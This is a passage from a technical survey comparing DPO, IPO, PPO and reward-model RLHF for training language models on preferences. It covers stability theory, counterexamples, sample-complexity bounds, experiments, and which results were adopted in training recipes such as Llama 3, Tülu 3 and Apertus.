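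In the South African president example with β = 1, the reference policy gives the correct answer with probability 0.2 and the current policy with probability 0.5. The exaggerated policy gives it with probability 0.8, and the other policy with probability 0.2, the same as the reference. At β = 0.1, both are close to the current policy, and PILAF changes much less. The correction also assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and is exact only for small errors. It therefore improves the direction of learning near responses the policy already produces but does little to discover new ones.

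### When repeated training becomes unstable

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, win rates are exact, and the policy can match them, DPO has the same optimum whichever responses are compared. Further rounds of comparisons and training can then only bring the policy closer to that optimum. Chen and colleagues show, mainly for IPO, what can happen when the optimum depends on the sampled responses. IPO rewards a response for its average win rate against those responses, so new samples change the optimum.

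Suppose the true scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and −3. If all three are equally common in the comparisons, A's average win rate is 0.158 higher than B's. If the policy learns to avoid C and the next comparisons are drawn from its outputs, they contain only A and B, and the difference rises to 0.231. With the same preferences, β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the policy's odds of producing A rather than B rise from about 5 to about 10.

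Chen and colleagues then let each round's policy affect the next in two ways. A fraction λ of the sampled responses comes from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed source. The reference policy also mixes the log-probabilities of the current policy, with weight a, and the original reference, with weight 1 − a.

If preferences form a cycle, the policy can chase it forever. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability ½ + c. A policy that happens to favour A makes C look good in the next round, because C beats A, and then B looks good because it beats C. With a uniform original reference and fixed source, the even split is unstable when

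a² + c²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

For win rates of 0.7 and fully on-policy sampling, this happens at any β below 0.115 with a fixed reference, and at any β below 0.265 when a = 0.9. When the reference is always the previous policy, training is unstable at every β if any samples come from the current policy. Chen and colleagues also prove that any set of preferences leads to a single stable policy if a + λN/(2β) is below 1, where N measures how far the win rates are from one half.

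Consistent preferences cause a different problem: refreshing the reference weakens the penalty even though β itself stays the same. For fixed samples, the long-run result is the IPO optimum with β(1 − a) in place of β, which follows from setting the policy equal to its own successor. If A beats B 70% of the time, IPO with β = 0.2 and an even reference gives A a probability of 0.73. Repeated training raises this to 0.99995 with a = 0.9, and with a = 1 the probability of B goes to zero. Drawing samples from a more varied source doesn't prevent this.

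Kim and colleagues identify the same fault in REBEL, a method that fits the policy's log-ratios to a reward model's score differences and uses the previous policy as the reference. K perfect rounds produce the same policy as a single round with β/K. In their chat experiment, REBEL's AlpacaEval win rate rose to 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that subtracts the reward already learned kept improving, to 44.1%. The differences are small but in the predicted direction.

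The evidence for oscillation is more artificial. Chen and colleagues built preferences among four responses from the ratings in HelpSteer, picking a quality such as helpfulness at random for each pair, and found 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. They then iterated the IPO formula 3,000 times without training a language model. Oscillations grew with both a and λ/β in the cyclic cases, and the policies collapsed in the strongly transitive ones. The cycles partly reflect how the test was built, because each pair could be judged on a different quality. Developers also usually run only a handful of rounds, far fewer than 3,000.

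## Formal comparisons of DPO with reward modelling and PPO

Most theorems that compare DPO with RLHF replace PPO with an idealised solver, which fits a reward model and then finds the exact optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) explicitly gives each method an oracle that solves its optimisation problems. The main theorem in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) names PPO, but the proof replaces PPO's policy with the closed-form optimum. Neither analysis includes PPO's clipping, value network or batch size.

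A theorem comparing DPO with an exact solver supports a claim about PPO only if PPO gets close to the optimum. Badly tuned PPO may lose to DPO even if the exact solver wins. If the exact solver loses because of errors in its reward model, PPO may do better than the solver, since a run that stops early exploits those errors less.

Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. Xu and colleagues trained CodeLlama-34B with PPO on APPS, a set of programming problems, and added three changes one at a time. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved when it generated five programs for each.

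| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| + normalised advantages | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| + larger batches | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| + moving reference | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

The first PPO run made the model much worse. The last change lets the reference policy slowly follow the trained policy, which weakens the KL penalty, as also happens in repeated rounds of DPO. The best PPO run therefore didn't optimize the fixed objective in the theorems.

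### A counterexample with three responses

Xu and colleagues proved that every policy the exact solver can produce also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot be produced by the solver. The first half follows from the derivation of DPO. A reward that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss has a closed-form optimal policy, and that policy's implicit reward has the same differences between responses to the same prompt, so it reaches the same loss. If an error in the reward model would lead the solver to a bad policy, DPO can therefore produce that policy too.

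The second half rests on one example. The reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 0.5 each and never gives y₃. The only label prefers y₁ to y₂. If the trained policy gives these two responses probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is

log(1 + (b/a)^β),

which is smallest whenever b = 0 and a is positive. DPO may therefore return (0.1, 0, 0.9), with 90% of the probability on a response that nobody judged. The exact solver can't, because its closed form multiplies the reference probability of y₃, which is zero.

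The problem with y₃ remains even without deterministic preferences, which make the fitted reward gap infinite. Suppose that only 80% of annotators prefer y₁, and let β = 1. The DPO loss then requires only that a = 4b. The exact solver returns (0.8, 0.2, 0), while DPO may return (0.08, 0.02, 0.9). Disagreement among annotators does rule out the specific policy that Xu and colleagues print.

The assumption that the reference policy never produces y₃ is harder to defend. If the reference instead gives y₃ a probability of 0.001, a reward model that scores y₁ at 1.39, y₂ at 0 and y₃ at about 10 fits the labels perfectly, and the exact solver then also produces y₃ 90% of the time. A language model gives every response a positive reference probability, so there the example separates the methods only if the reward model's scores are limited, as they are in the coverage separation of Song and colleagues.

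Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight responses. Both DPO and the reward model overrated some responses that the data didn't cover. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23, whereas PPO, with its explicit KL penalty, kept such responses unlikely.

### PPO and DPO on language models

The larger experiments of Xu and colleagues favour PPO, but they show how strongly DPO's results depend on its data. One set of experiments used Llama-2-7B and SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness in the table is relative to a model that the dataset's creators released.

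| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after supervised training on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| + dropping pairs with two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| + dropping pairs with two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after supervised training on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

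Changing the starting model and the data, but not the loss, raised DPO's safety rate by 40 percentage points. Iterative DPO, which used new responses labelled by a reward model, then matched PPO on safety but remained much less helpful.

The methods were closer on HH-RLHF. An independent reward model gave average scores of 0.611 to DPO, 0.678 to iterative DPO and 0.718 to PPO. When GPT-4 compared the responses, PPO won 42% of the time and lost 30% against DPO, and won 36% and lost 28% against iterative DPO.

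The largest gaps came from programming. On CodeContest, a set of competition problems, CodeLlama-34B solved 15.2% of the test problems after supervised fine-tuning, 22.4% after PPO and 3.2% after iterative DPO. After ordinary DPO it solved none and produced many meaningless fragments of code. On the introductory APPS problems, iterative DPO also fell below the supervised model at every size, though only slightly at 13 billion parameters. PPO improved with size, trailing the supervised model at 7 billion parameters (29.4% to 30.0%) and leading it at 13 and 34 billion.

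PPO had no learned reward model in these programming experiments, so the results don't measure how well reward modelling works. PPO received a reward of 10 when a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. Ordinary DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs in a fixed dataset, and iterative DPO learned from pairs labelled by the same kind of tests. The comparison shows that PPO makes better use of nearly perfect feedback than DPO does, but the usual feedback is noisy human preferences.

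Ivison and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, separately varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts for policy training, and found that they mattered in that order. Better data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%, while PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. Larger reward models raised mathematics results by up to 5% but changed little elsewhere. These maximums come from different comparisons, so they can't be added up to explain any single gap. They suggest that a developer with poor data gains more from better data than from switching from DPO to PPO.

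### When the reward and policy classes match

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline for theoretical comparison, a case where DPO and reward modelling with PPO should perform equally well. In this case, the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy's implicit reward, and both optimisations are exact.

1. The reward model maximises the Bradley-Terry likelihood of the labels over its class.

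2. DPO maximises the same likelihood over the class of implicit rewards. As the classes are equal, both searches have the same solutions.

3. A policy is the optimum for its own implicit reward. When the second stage of RLHF optimises that reward, it returns the policy that DPO had already found.

The result holds for any number of labels and any coverage. With a reference policy, the theorem also requires the policy class to contain the policy that DPO would choose if it could search over all distributions. If several rewards fit the labels equally well, the methods share a set of solutions, and the theorem doesn't determine which solution each training run reaches.

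Swamy and colleagues add an argument from information theory. Passing the labels through a reward model can lose information about people's preferences, and sampling from the policy can't add any. On this view, the success of two-stage RLHF needs explaining.

### Who wins when a class is too small

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the reward model class can't represent the true reward, the policy class can't represent the optimal policy, or both. It assumes unlimited labels, Bradley-Terry preferences and exact optimisation, and judges policies by the penalised objective under the true reward.

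| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimum | Tie | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy class does not | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win; a tie if the classes match |

Three responses, A, B and C, are enough to show a strict gap in either direction. A and B have a reward of 1, and C has a reward of 0. The reference policy is uniform, annotators compare all pairs equally often, and β = 0.1.

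Suppose first that the policy is too weak. It has one parameter θ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, as in the preference-reversal example of Gopalan and colleagues. Comparisons of A with C push θ up exactly as hard as comparisons of B with C push it down, and A and B tie. DPO therefore stays at θ = 0 whatever the reward gap, and its penalised objective is 0.667. An exact solver that knows the true reward can simply choose a side. At θ = 10 it gives A almost always and reaches 0.890. (Once β exceeds a third of the reward gap, moving costs more than it earns, and the solver stays at the reference too.)

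In the reverse case, the policy can take any form, but the reward model must score C halfway between A and B. The best fit gives all three the same score, so the exact solver returns the reference policy, which has an objective of 0.667. DPO fits the preferences directly, gives A and B half the probability each, and reaches 0.959.

When the policy class and the reward class are both too small, the outcome depends on which learned reward is better. RLHF can produce a worse policy than DPO even with a larger reward class that contains all the implicit rewards. Shi and colleagues prove this with a policy class restricted to θ ≥ 10 and a reward class with one extra member, equal to twice the true reward. That member fits the labels better than any implicit reward, so RLHF selects it and overshoots to θ = 20, while DPO stops at the correct value of 10. But the loss is only about 0.000005. Several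 of the strict inequalities are existence results of this kind, which don't indicate how large a gap to expect.

### What online DPO can repair

Collecting new comparisons from the current policy helps in some of these cases, but not all. Shi and colleagues consider the weak policy again, with rewards of 12 for A and B and 0 for C, β = 1, and θ limited to the range from −2 to 2. Online DPO still ends at θ = 0, even with the PILAF sampler. If the policy favours A, it assigns A a better than even chance of beating B, but the labels are evenly split because the two rewards are equal, so training lowers θ again. The objective stays at 8.0, although 9.9 is possible.

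The result changes when the reward model has the same weakness as the policy and the rewards are 24, 12 and 0. RLHF and offline DPO both settle at θ ≈ 0.76, with an objective of 15.6. Only the comparisons of B with C pull θ down in this problem. Online DPO makes A more likely, so those comparisons become rare and θ rises to its limit of 2, where the objective is 20.3.

Online DPO performs better here because it receives new labels that follow the true preferences, while the reward model is still trained on the old ones. A developer could also retrain the reward model on new labels, and Shi and colleagues expect online RLHF to benefit in the same way. The rewards are also extreme, since a gap of 12 means that annotators choose the worse response about six times in a million.

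Which cell of the table describes real models is an empirical matter, but Shi and colleagues give a reason to expect the policy to be the weaker part. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy has to choose each token before the rest of the response exists, so its probabilities must reflect how good the possible continuations are. For every token but the last, the optimal policy weights the reference probability by exp(q*/β), where

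q*(token) = β log E[ exp(q*(next token)/β) ],

and the average is over the next tokens that the reference policy would produce. At the last token q* equals the reward. The target of DPO thus combines the reward with the behaviour of the reference model at every position, and it can be complicated even when the reward is simple. This fits the practice in InstructGPT, where a reward model with 6 billion parameters trained a policy with 175 billion.

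Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layer block and output head. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, and lost when the reward model was weak, whether or not the policy was also weak. They use the same predictions to explain earlier findings. The original DPO paper reported a win over PPO, whose reward model started from GPT-2-large and was relatively weak, whereas Ivison and colleagues found that PPO can win with a good reward model. This explanation is plausible, but those studies didn't measure what either model class could express, so Shi and colleagues matched them to the predictions after the results were known.

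### A sparse reward and the number of labels

RLHF can also have an advantage when both classes contain the truth but labels are limited. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the model writes two tokens, and the reward has one part for the first token and another for the pair. The first part depends on only k of d features, so its weight vector is *sparse*, meaning most of its entries are zero.

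A reward model can learn the two parts separately. In DPO, the choice of the first token must account for the second, so the log-ratio for the first token must equal that token's reward plus the value of what is likely to follow. That value depends on the reference policy and can involve all d features, so the policy does not preserve the sparsity of the reward.

Up to constants and logarithmic terms for the confidence level, the squared error of the learned reward gaps on the compared pairs is

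- d/n for DPO
- k log d / n for reward learning with an estimator that uses at most k features

With d = 1,000 and k = 10, the numerators are 1,000 and about 69, so DPO would need about 14 times as many labels for the same accuracy. The theorem also shows that once n is at least of order d², no other way of fitting the DPO model can beat the d/n rate in the hardest cases.

The advantage comes from the estimator as much as from the reward model. Ordinary maximum likelihood ignores sparsity, so its guarantee is d/n for a linear reward model too. The estimator in the second bound must find the best set of k features, and there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose 10 features from 1,000. A practical alternative penalizes the absolute size of the weights, but its guarantee is only √(k log d / n). At a million labels, roughly where the lower bound for DPO begins to apply, this guarantee is 0.0083,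 compared with 0.001 for DPO. The practical estimator may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't prove a separation for it.

Real rewards may also be less sparse. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a fine-tuned reward model with frozen features needed 4.2% to 7.5% of those features. If d is 1,000, k is then between 42 and 75, and the advantage falls from a factor of 14 to a factor of between 2 and 3.5. The proof covers only two-token responses and fixes the second token's weights in advance.

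In an experiment on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, an explicit reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the number of pairs fell, on both of the dataset's kinds of preference. This supports the prediction that DPO needs more data. It doesn't test whether sparsity is the cause, because the experiment neither measured nor varied how sparse the reward was.

### Bounds that depend on reward and policy dimensions

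Nika and colleagues had earlier compared the methods for linear rewards with d_R features and log-linear policies with d_P features. They measure the shortfall in true reward from the best policy with no KL penalty. Leaving out logarithms and coverage coefficients, the bounds are

RLHF:  β D + √(d_R/n)

DPO:  β D + d_P/(βn)

where D is the KL divergence of that best policy from the reference. Both methods pay βD because they optimise a penalised objective and the bounds judge them by an unpenalised one.

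For a fixed β, DPO's second term shrinks faster as labels accumulate, but reducing β to lower the first term raises the second. With β = √(d_P/n), the second term becomes √(d_P/n), and the comparison with RLHF depends on the policy and reward dimensions. With 100,000 labels, 100 reward features and 1,000 policy features, the term is 0.1 for DPO and 0.032 for RLHF. RLHF's advantage disappears if the dimensions are equal.

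RLHF's bound keeps improving as β approaches zero, which conflicts with the usual reasons for having a KL penalty. This happens because a linear reward extrapolates to responses nobody compared, and the coverage coefficients account for the error when it extrapolates poorly. Nika and colleagues set out to compare existing methods, and unlike Zhu and colleagues, they don't add pessimism to remove that error.

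The comparison also goes beyond exact solvers to cover gradient descent for DPO and a version of the natural policy gradient for RLHF. After t steps on n labels, DPO's optimisation error falls as (1/β)(1 − β/n)^t. With β = 0.1 and 100,000 labels, reducing it by a factor of about 2.7 takes a million steps. RLHF's error has one term for fitting the reward, which falls as (1 − 1/n)^t, and another for the policy, which falls as e^(−t)/β. The policy term falls very fast, but this rate is for an idealised update on a small problem, not for PPO on a language model.

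If the true reward isn't linear, RLHF has an additional error ε_app that more labels can't remove. DPO has an additional term β KL(π_θ* ‖ π*), where π_θ* is the best log-linear policy and π* the best policy of any form. Nika and colleagues conclude that tuning β can make this term vanish. That requires the KL divergence to grow more slowly than 1/β as β falls, which it may not. By the derivation of DPO, the term equals the shortfall of π_θ* relative to π* in the penalised objective. If the rewards in the one-parameter example are changed to 1 for C and 0 for A and B, the policy can never give C a probability above one third, so the shortfall approaches two thirds as β goes to zero.

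### A gap between generating and verifying

None of these bounds explains a difference between two models of the same size that train on the same labels. Swamy and colleagues set up this situation with Pythia models and the TL;DR summarisation data, starting the policy and the reward model from the same checkpoint. They trained both an offline and an online arm with DPO to avoid comparing two optimisers. The offline arm used the human comparisons. In the online arm, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair.

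The equivalence theorem predicts equal performance, but online training clearly outperformed offline DPO when GPT-4o judged the outputs. Its win rate stayed 10 to 12 points higher as the amount of human data varied. A further round of online training even improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, although the reward model had learned from the same human labels. Extra gradient steps don't explain this, since a second pass of offline DPO over the data did not close the gap.

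Swamy and colleagues then examined several explanations.

*Samples from the current policy are valuable in themselves.* They doubt this because of the argument from information theory.

Offline methods stay less close to the reference policy, which probably contributes to the gap with online methods. But both arms used the same regulariser, and Song and colleagues' explicit KL term had not closed the gap.

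*More samples make the optimisation easier.* They nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training, and the win rate hardly changed.

*Reward models can use more varied data.* Online training still improved the offline DPO policy when the human comparisons were replaced with pairs drawn only from the supervised model and labelled by GPT-4o.

Reward models were more accurate than implicit rewards on held-out pairs from the training distribution, so they had an advantage even without a change in the kind of text. They also chose better summaries from a large set of samples, which is consistent with better generalisation to new kinds of text.

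That last finding led to their own hypothesis. For many problems, checking an answer is easier than producing one. Checking a path through a maze only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires knowing the right turn at every junction. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the first stage of RLHF will find a fairly simple reward. The second stage then considers only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all policies, even though the reward and policy classes are the same size in theory.

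A reward model much smaller than the policy selected the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging these summaries is fairly simple.

A stronger test removes the difference in difficulty, which should also remove the advantage of online training. In one experiment, the model wrote summaries of only two words, which leaves little to plan. Online DPO then improved on offline DPO by about one point at most. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written summary appear in the generated one in the same order. Computing ROUGE-L requires knowing the human-written summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training brought no improvement. A second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the model still had room to improve.

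Both results fit the hypothesis, though each has another possible explanation. Coverage ratios multiply across tokens, so theories based on coverage also predict a smaller gap for two-word summaries. The ROUGE-L experiment keeps the summaries long, so it is the better test. But a reward model that can't see the human-written summary may just be inaccurate, and an inaccurate reward model wouldn't help under any theory. It would be useful to repeat the test on a task where the reward is complicated but the reward model still learns it well.

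### Where the assumptions conflict

In all of these papers, the methods coincide when the reward and policy classes both contain the truth, labels are unlimited and optimisation is exact. Shi and colleagues point out that each method returns the best available policy for some reward, explicit in RLHF and implicit in DPO, so comparing the methods amounts to comparing the two rewards. Three of the papers attribute RLHF's advantage to a reward that is simpler than the optimal policy, whether it has fewer dimensions, fewer active features or a form that is easier for a network to learn.

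These papers disagree about what simplicity means. In Nika and colleagues' bounds, adding features to the reward model makes RLHF worse. Swamy and colleagues found no harm in a larger reward model, and their explanation depends on what the network tends to learn rather than its number of parameters. Shi and colleagues note that DPO and reward learning need the same number of labels if reward and policy are both linear in the same features of the whole response. The gap they prove between the two methods appears only when the policy works token by token.

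The equivalence that Swamy and colleagues prove holds however poor the coverage, as long as the reward and policy classes match. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs better coverage than RLHF. The two theorems are compatible because Song and colleagues limit the reward model's scores, so the classes no longer match. Xu and colleagues break the match in a different way, with a response that the exact solver can never produce.

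The word "online" also has different meanings in different papers. In the theorems of Shi and colleagues, online DPO receives new labels from the true preferences, but in the experiments of Swamy and colleagues it receives only a reward model's labels and counts as a form of two-stage RLHF. Shi and colleagues cite one of those experiments as evidence that online DPO can't overcome a weak policy class. This evidence is weak because the samples had no new labels from the true preferences and online training improved the offline DPO policy.

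The two explanations predict different results on very large datasets. If RLHF does better because simple rewards take fewer labels to learn, the gap should close once there are enough labels to determine the policy directly. If it does better because the policy class is too small, the gap should remain. The steady difference of 10 to 12 points on TL;DR fits both explanations, because even the full dataset may be far too small to show the gap closing.

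## Which results changed training practice

Developers can end up doing what a theorem recommends without having read it, because trial and error may lead to the same method. A good case that a result influenced practice therefore needs three things:

- a published recipe that uses the method or cites the result
- evidence that the result came before the recipe
- an ablation, which is an experiment that changes one part of a recipe, in support of the choice

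A result that meets all three criteria counts as *adopted*. If the practice came first, the result explained what practitioners were already doing. Other methods are options in training software but seldom appear in recipes, and for some there is no public evidence that anyone uses them.

The test works poorly for closed laboratories, which publish little about how they train and may use methods that appear in no public recipe. For example, OpenAI sells DPO as a fine-tuning service, which *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used to train GPT-4.1 mini on several hundred preference pairs. This shows that OpenAI runs DPO for its customers, but not whether it trains its own models that way.

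### DPO as the clearest case

The DPO loss itself changed training practice. Researchers at Stanford derived it before anyone trained a major model with it, and it then spread widely. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among the earlier models that used DPO, and the Jais 2 models use it too. The Japanese models in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) go through DPO after supervised fine-tuning.

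Two developers compared DPO with PPO. Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, compared the two methods for *Tulu 3* (2024). PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. PPO also had a slightly lower average score, but Ai2 trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and notes that more work might have raised PPO's score.

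Practical convenience seems to have influenced the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning more than any theorem about which method is better. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, writes that DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in most careful comparisons. He thinks developers use DPO anyway because it is simple and lets them try new data quickly.

Much of the later spread came from copying existing recipes. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) ran the DPO settings of Ai2's OLMo 3 in TRL, Hugging Face's training library, and changed little except the maximum text length. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) applied the recipe of the older OLMo 2 to many base models, using the same 378,301 pairs for each. Ai2 had built those pairs *on-policy*, from responses of its own fine-tuned model. For the other models the pairs were off-policy, so the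 data no longer matched the policy as coverage theory requires, even though every setting stayed the same. This was a sensible choice for a study of identical training, which needs identical data, but other users of a public dataset face the same mismatch.

### The supervised term in Llama 3

For Llama 3, Meta removed special formatting tokens from the DPO loss and added a supervised term on the preferred response, with a weight of 0.2. Meta says it added the term to keep the desired format and to prevent preferred responses from losing probability.

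For these reasons Meta cites *Smaug*, by Pal and colleagues at the company Abacus.AI, and *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), by Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University. Meta's description of its DPO stage doesn't compare scores with and without the supervised term, but Pang and colleagues had found the term crucial in their experiments on reasoning. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling models of the Chinese company Ant Group, also follows Pang and colleagues in adding it. The supervised term therefore counts as adopted, based on experiments by company researchers and their collaborators.

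There is less evidence that the theorems justifying this term as a form of pessimism changed practice. All three papers with that argument appeared in May 2024, after *Smaug* and Pang and colleagues' paper, so they explained a practice that already existed. Meta's stated reasons for using the term don't mention coverage or uncertain rewards. The theorems also give little help in choosing the term's weight, which in theory depends on how well the data cover a good policy. A TRL recipe on Mintlify's *dpo trainer* page gives the supervised loss a weight of 1.0 and the DPO loss 0.8, while the settings Ai2 lists for Tülu 3 include no supervised term.

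Meta's decision to leave formatting tokens out of the loss has a similar history. Meta saw models repeat their endings or stop abruptly, and suspected that this happened because the marker that ends a response appears in both members of a pair, so the loss raises its probability after one text and lowers it after the other. A few months later, Razin and colleagues published their more general account of how responses interfere through shared parameters. Ant Group did the opposite in a training phase devoted to formatting, keeping only the formatting tokens in the loss so that training would not penalise sound reasoning in a rejected response.

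### Length normalisation

The log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, so long responses tend to have large log-ratios. Suppose training makes every token in a pair of responses about 10% more likely, a gain of 0.1 in log-probability. The log-ratio of a 400-token preferred response rises by 40, and that of a 100-token rejected response rises by 10. The margin between them grows by 30 even though the model has learned nothing about which response is better.

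Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens |y| in the response:

L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − (β/|y_l|) log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

In the example, the two normalised log-ratios both rise by 0.1, and the margin stays the same.

This looks like a break with the derivation of DPO, because β log Z(x) no longer cancels once each response has its own β. But the loss is still exact for a different penalty. Replace the KL term with

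Σ_y (β/|y|) [ π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − π(y|x) + π_ref(y|x) ],

which charges long responses less. Setting the derivative of the reward minus this penalty to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives

r(x,y) = (β/|y|) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + c(x),

and the constant c(x) cancels between two responses to the same prompt. The optimal ratio is exp(|y|(r − c)/β). With β = 5, a response whose reward exceeds c(x) by 0.1 becomes 7.4 times as likely if it has 100 tokens and about 22,000 times as likely if it has 500. Guarantees that depend on the largest ratio therefore become weaker for long responses.

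Length normalisation comes from SimPO, a method by researchers at the University of Virginia and Princeton that also drops the reference policy. Ai2 tested SimPO and other methods on an early Tülu 3 model with the UltraFeedback data. The table gives the average benchmark scores.

| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, before preference training | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 to 52.9 |
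| PPO | 2 | 54.5 to 55.5 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Ai2 chose length-normalised DPO because it was the only method to beat the starting model, but the comparison was uneven. Ai2 tried six settings for it and one for ordinary DPO. The best length-normalised run made one pass over the data, while the ordinary DPO run made three. With three passes and otherwise the same settings, length-normalised DPO scored 53.4, below ordinary DPO. Cutting the passes from three to one therefore added 3.9 points, more than the best run's 2.1-point lead over ordinary DPO.

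Better evidence came later from Apertus, an open model family led by ETH Zürich and EPFL. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the team ran 60 configurations of ordinary DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model and 16 of the normalised version. The best ordinary run gained 4.1 points over the supervised model, and the best normalised run gained 5.5. Extra tuning doesn't explain the normalised version's advantage, since it was tried in fewer configurations.

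Length normalisation meets all three parts of the test and is the best example of a change to the loss that moved from a university paper into several model families. It did not come from any of the theorems on coverage or misspecification. Ai2 and the Apertus team both took only length normalisation from SimPO and kept the reference policy that SimPO removes.

### Quantile rewards in Apertus

The first Apertus release is a rare case of developers choosing a newer method over DPO partly because of a known fault in DPO. The team explains in *Apertus* (2025) that comparisons carry less information than absolute scores, and that DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair and shift probability to unfamiliar text. It therefore used *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), or QRPO, published two months earlier.

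QRPO avoids the problem of the normaliser Z(x) instead of cancelling it. It replaces each reward with a percentile q, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. If ties are negligible, percentiles of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(q/β) dq = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

for every prompt. With Z known, one response and its percentile are enough to set a target for the log-ratio, namely q/β − log Z. The loss is the squared distance from that target, multiplied by β².

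The release used a length-normalised version in which β divided by the length averaged about 0.03. At that value, β log Z is 0.895, so only responses above roughly the 89th percentile should become more likely, and the rest less likely. Developers can use this threshold, which DPO's loss does not provide, to tell in advance which drops in probability are correct.

In the team's ablations, QRPO and DPO performed similarly at 8 billion parameters, and QRPO did better at 70 billion. QRPO counts as adopted, though the release that used it came from the same university environment as the method. A year later, *Apertus 1.5* used DPO again, at both sizes.

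### Sampling from the current policy

Fresh samples were already common in training recipes before the theorems on online learning were proved. Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds and collected new human comparisons in each, following its practice for Llama 2. It trained the reward model on all the comparisons gathered so far, but trained DPO mainly on the latest batches. Its stated reason was that these came from models close to the current policy. This division fits the finding of Song and colleagues that DPO needs better coverage than a reward model does. Because the rounds came from Llama 2, though, the theory explains the design better than it explains why Meta adopted it.

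Ai2 then tested the idea with a fixed dataset. It compared pairs written entirely by other models with pairs in which one response came from the Tülu 3 model. Including the model's own responses raised the average score after DPO.

Recipes from 2025, by contrast, used preference data that the model in training did not write. According to Lambert, the data for both OLMo 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 pair a response from Qwen3 32B with one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. This approach is based on the *Delta Learning* hypothesis that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality or source of either. It shows that developers can get good results with data for which the coverage theorems give only weak guarantees. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which give upper bounds on error and worst cases.

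*Apertus 1.5* gives the most detailed recent comparison of offline and online training. The table shows its 8-billion-parameter model's scores on two instruction-following tests. "Checkable rewards" means reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answer.

| Training after the supervised stage | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
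| Checkable rewards | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Checkable rewards, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO did as well on IFEval as training with programs that check the constraints IFEval measures. The offline runs used responses from 24 other models, but they also differed from the online runs in using a larger judge and the length-normalised loss. On a broader average, an earlier checkpoint gained 4.4 points from online DPO and 3.7 from offline DPO. Changing the online learning rate lowered the online gain to 3.3 or 3.2, so a poor learning rate could have put offline DPO ahead.

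The team trained the final 8-billion-parameter model with online DPO alone. At 70 billion parameters, the same method produced short, brittle answers, so the team had to run offline DPO first. For the online method, the team cites Guo and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that in 2024 proposed using a language model to label fresh samples. This report therefore classifies online DPO as adopted in practice and the theorems about coverage as explanations.

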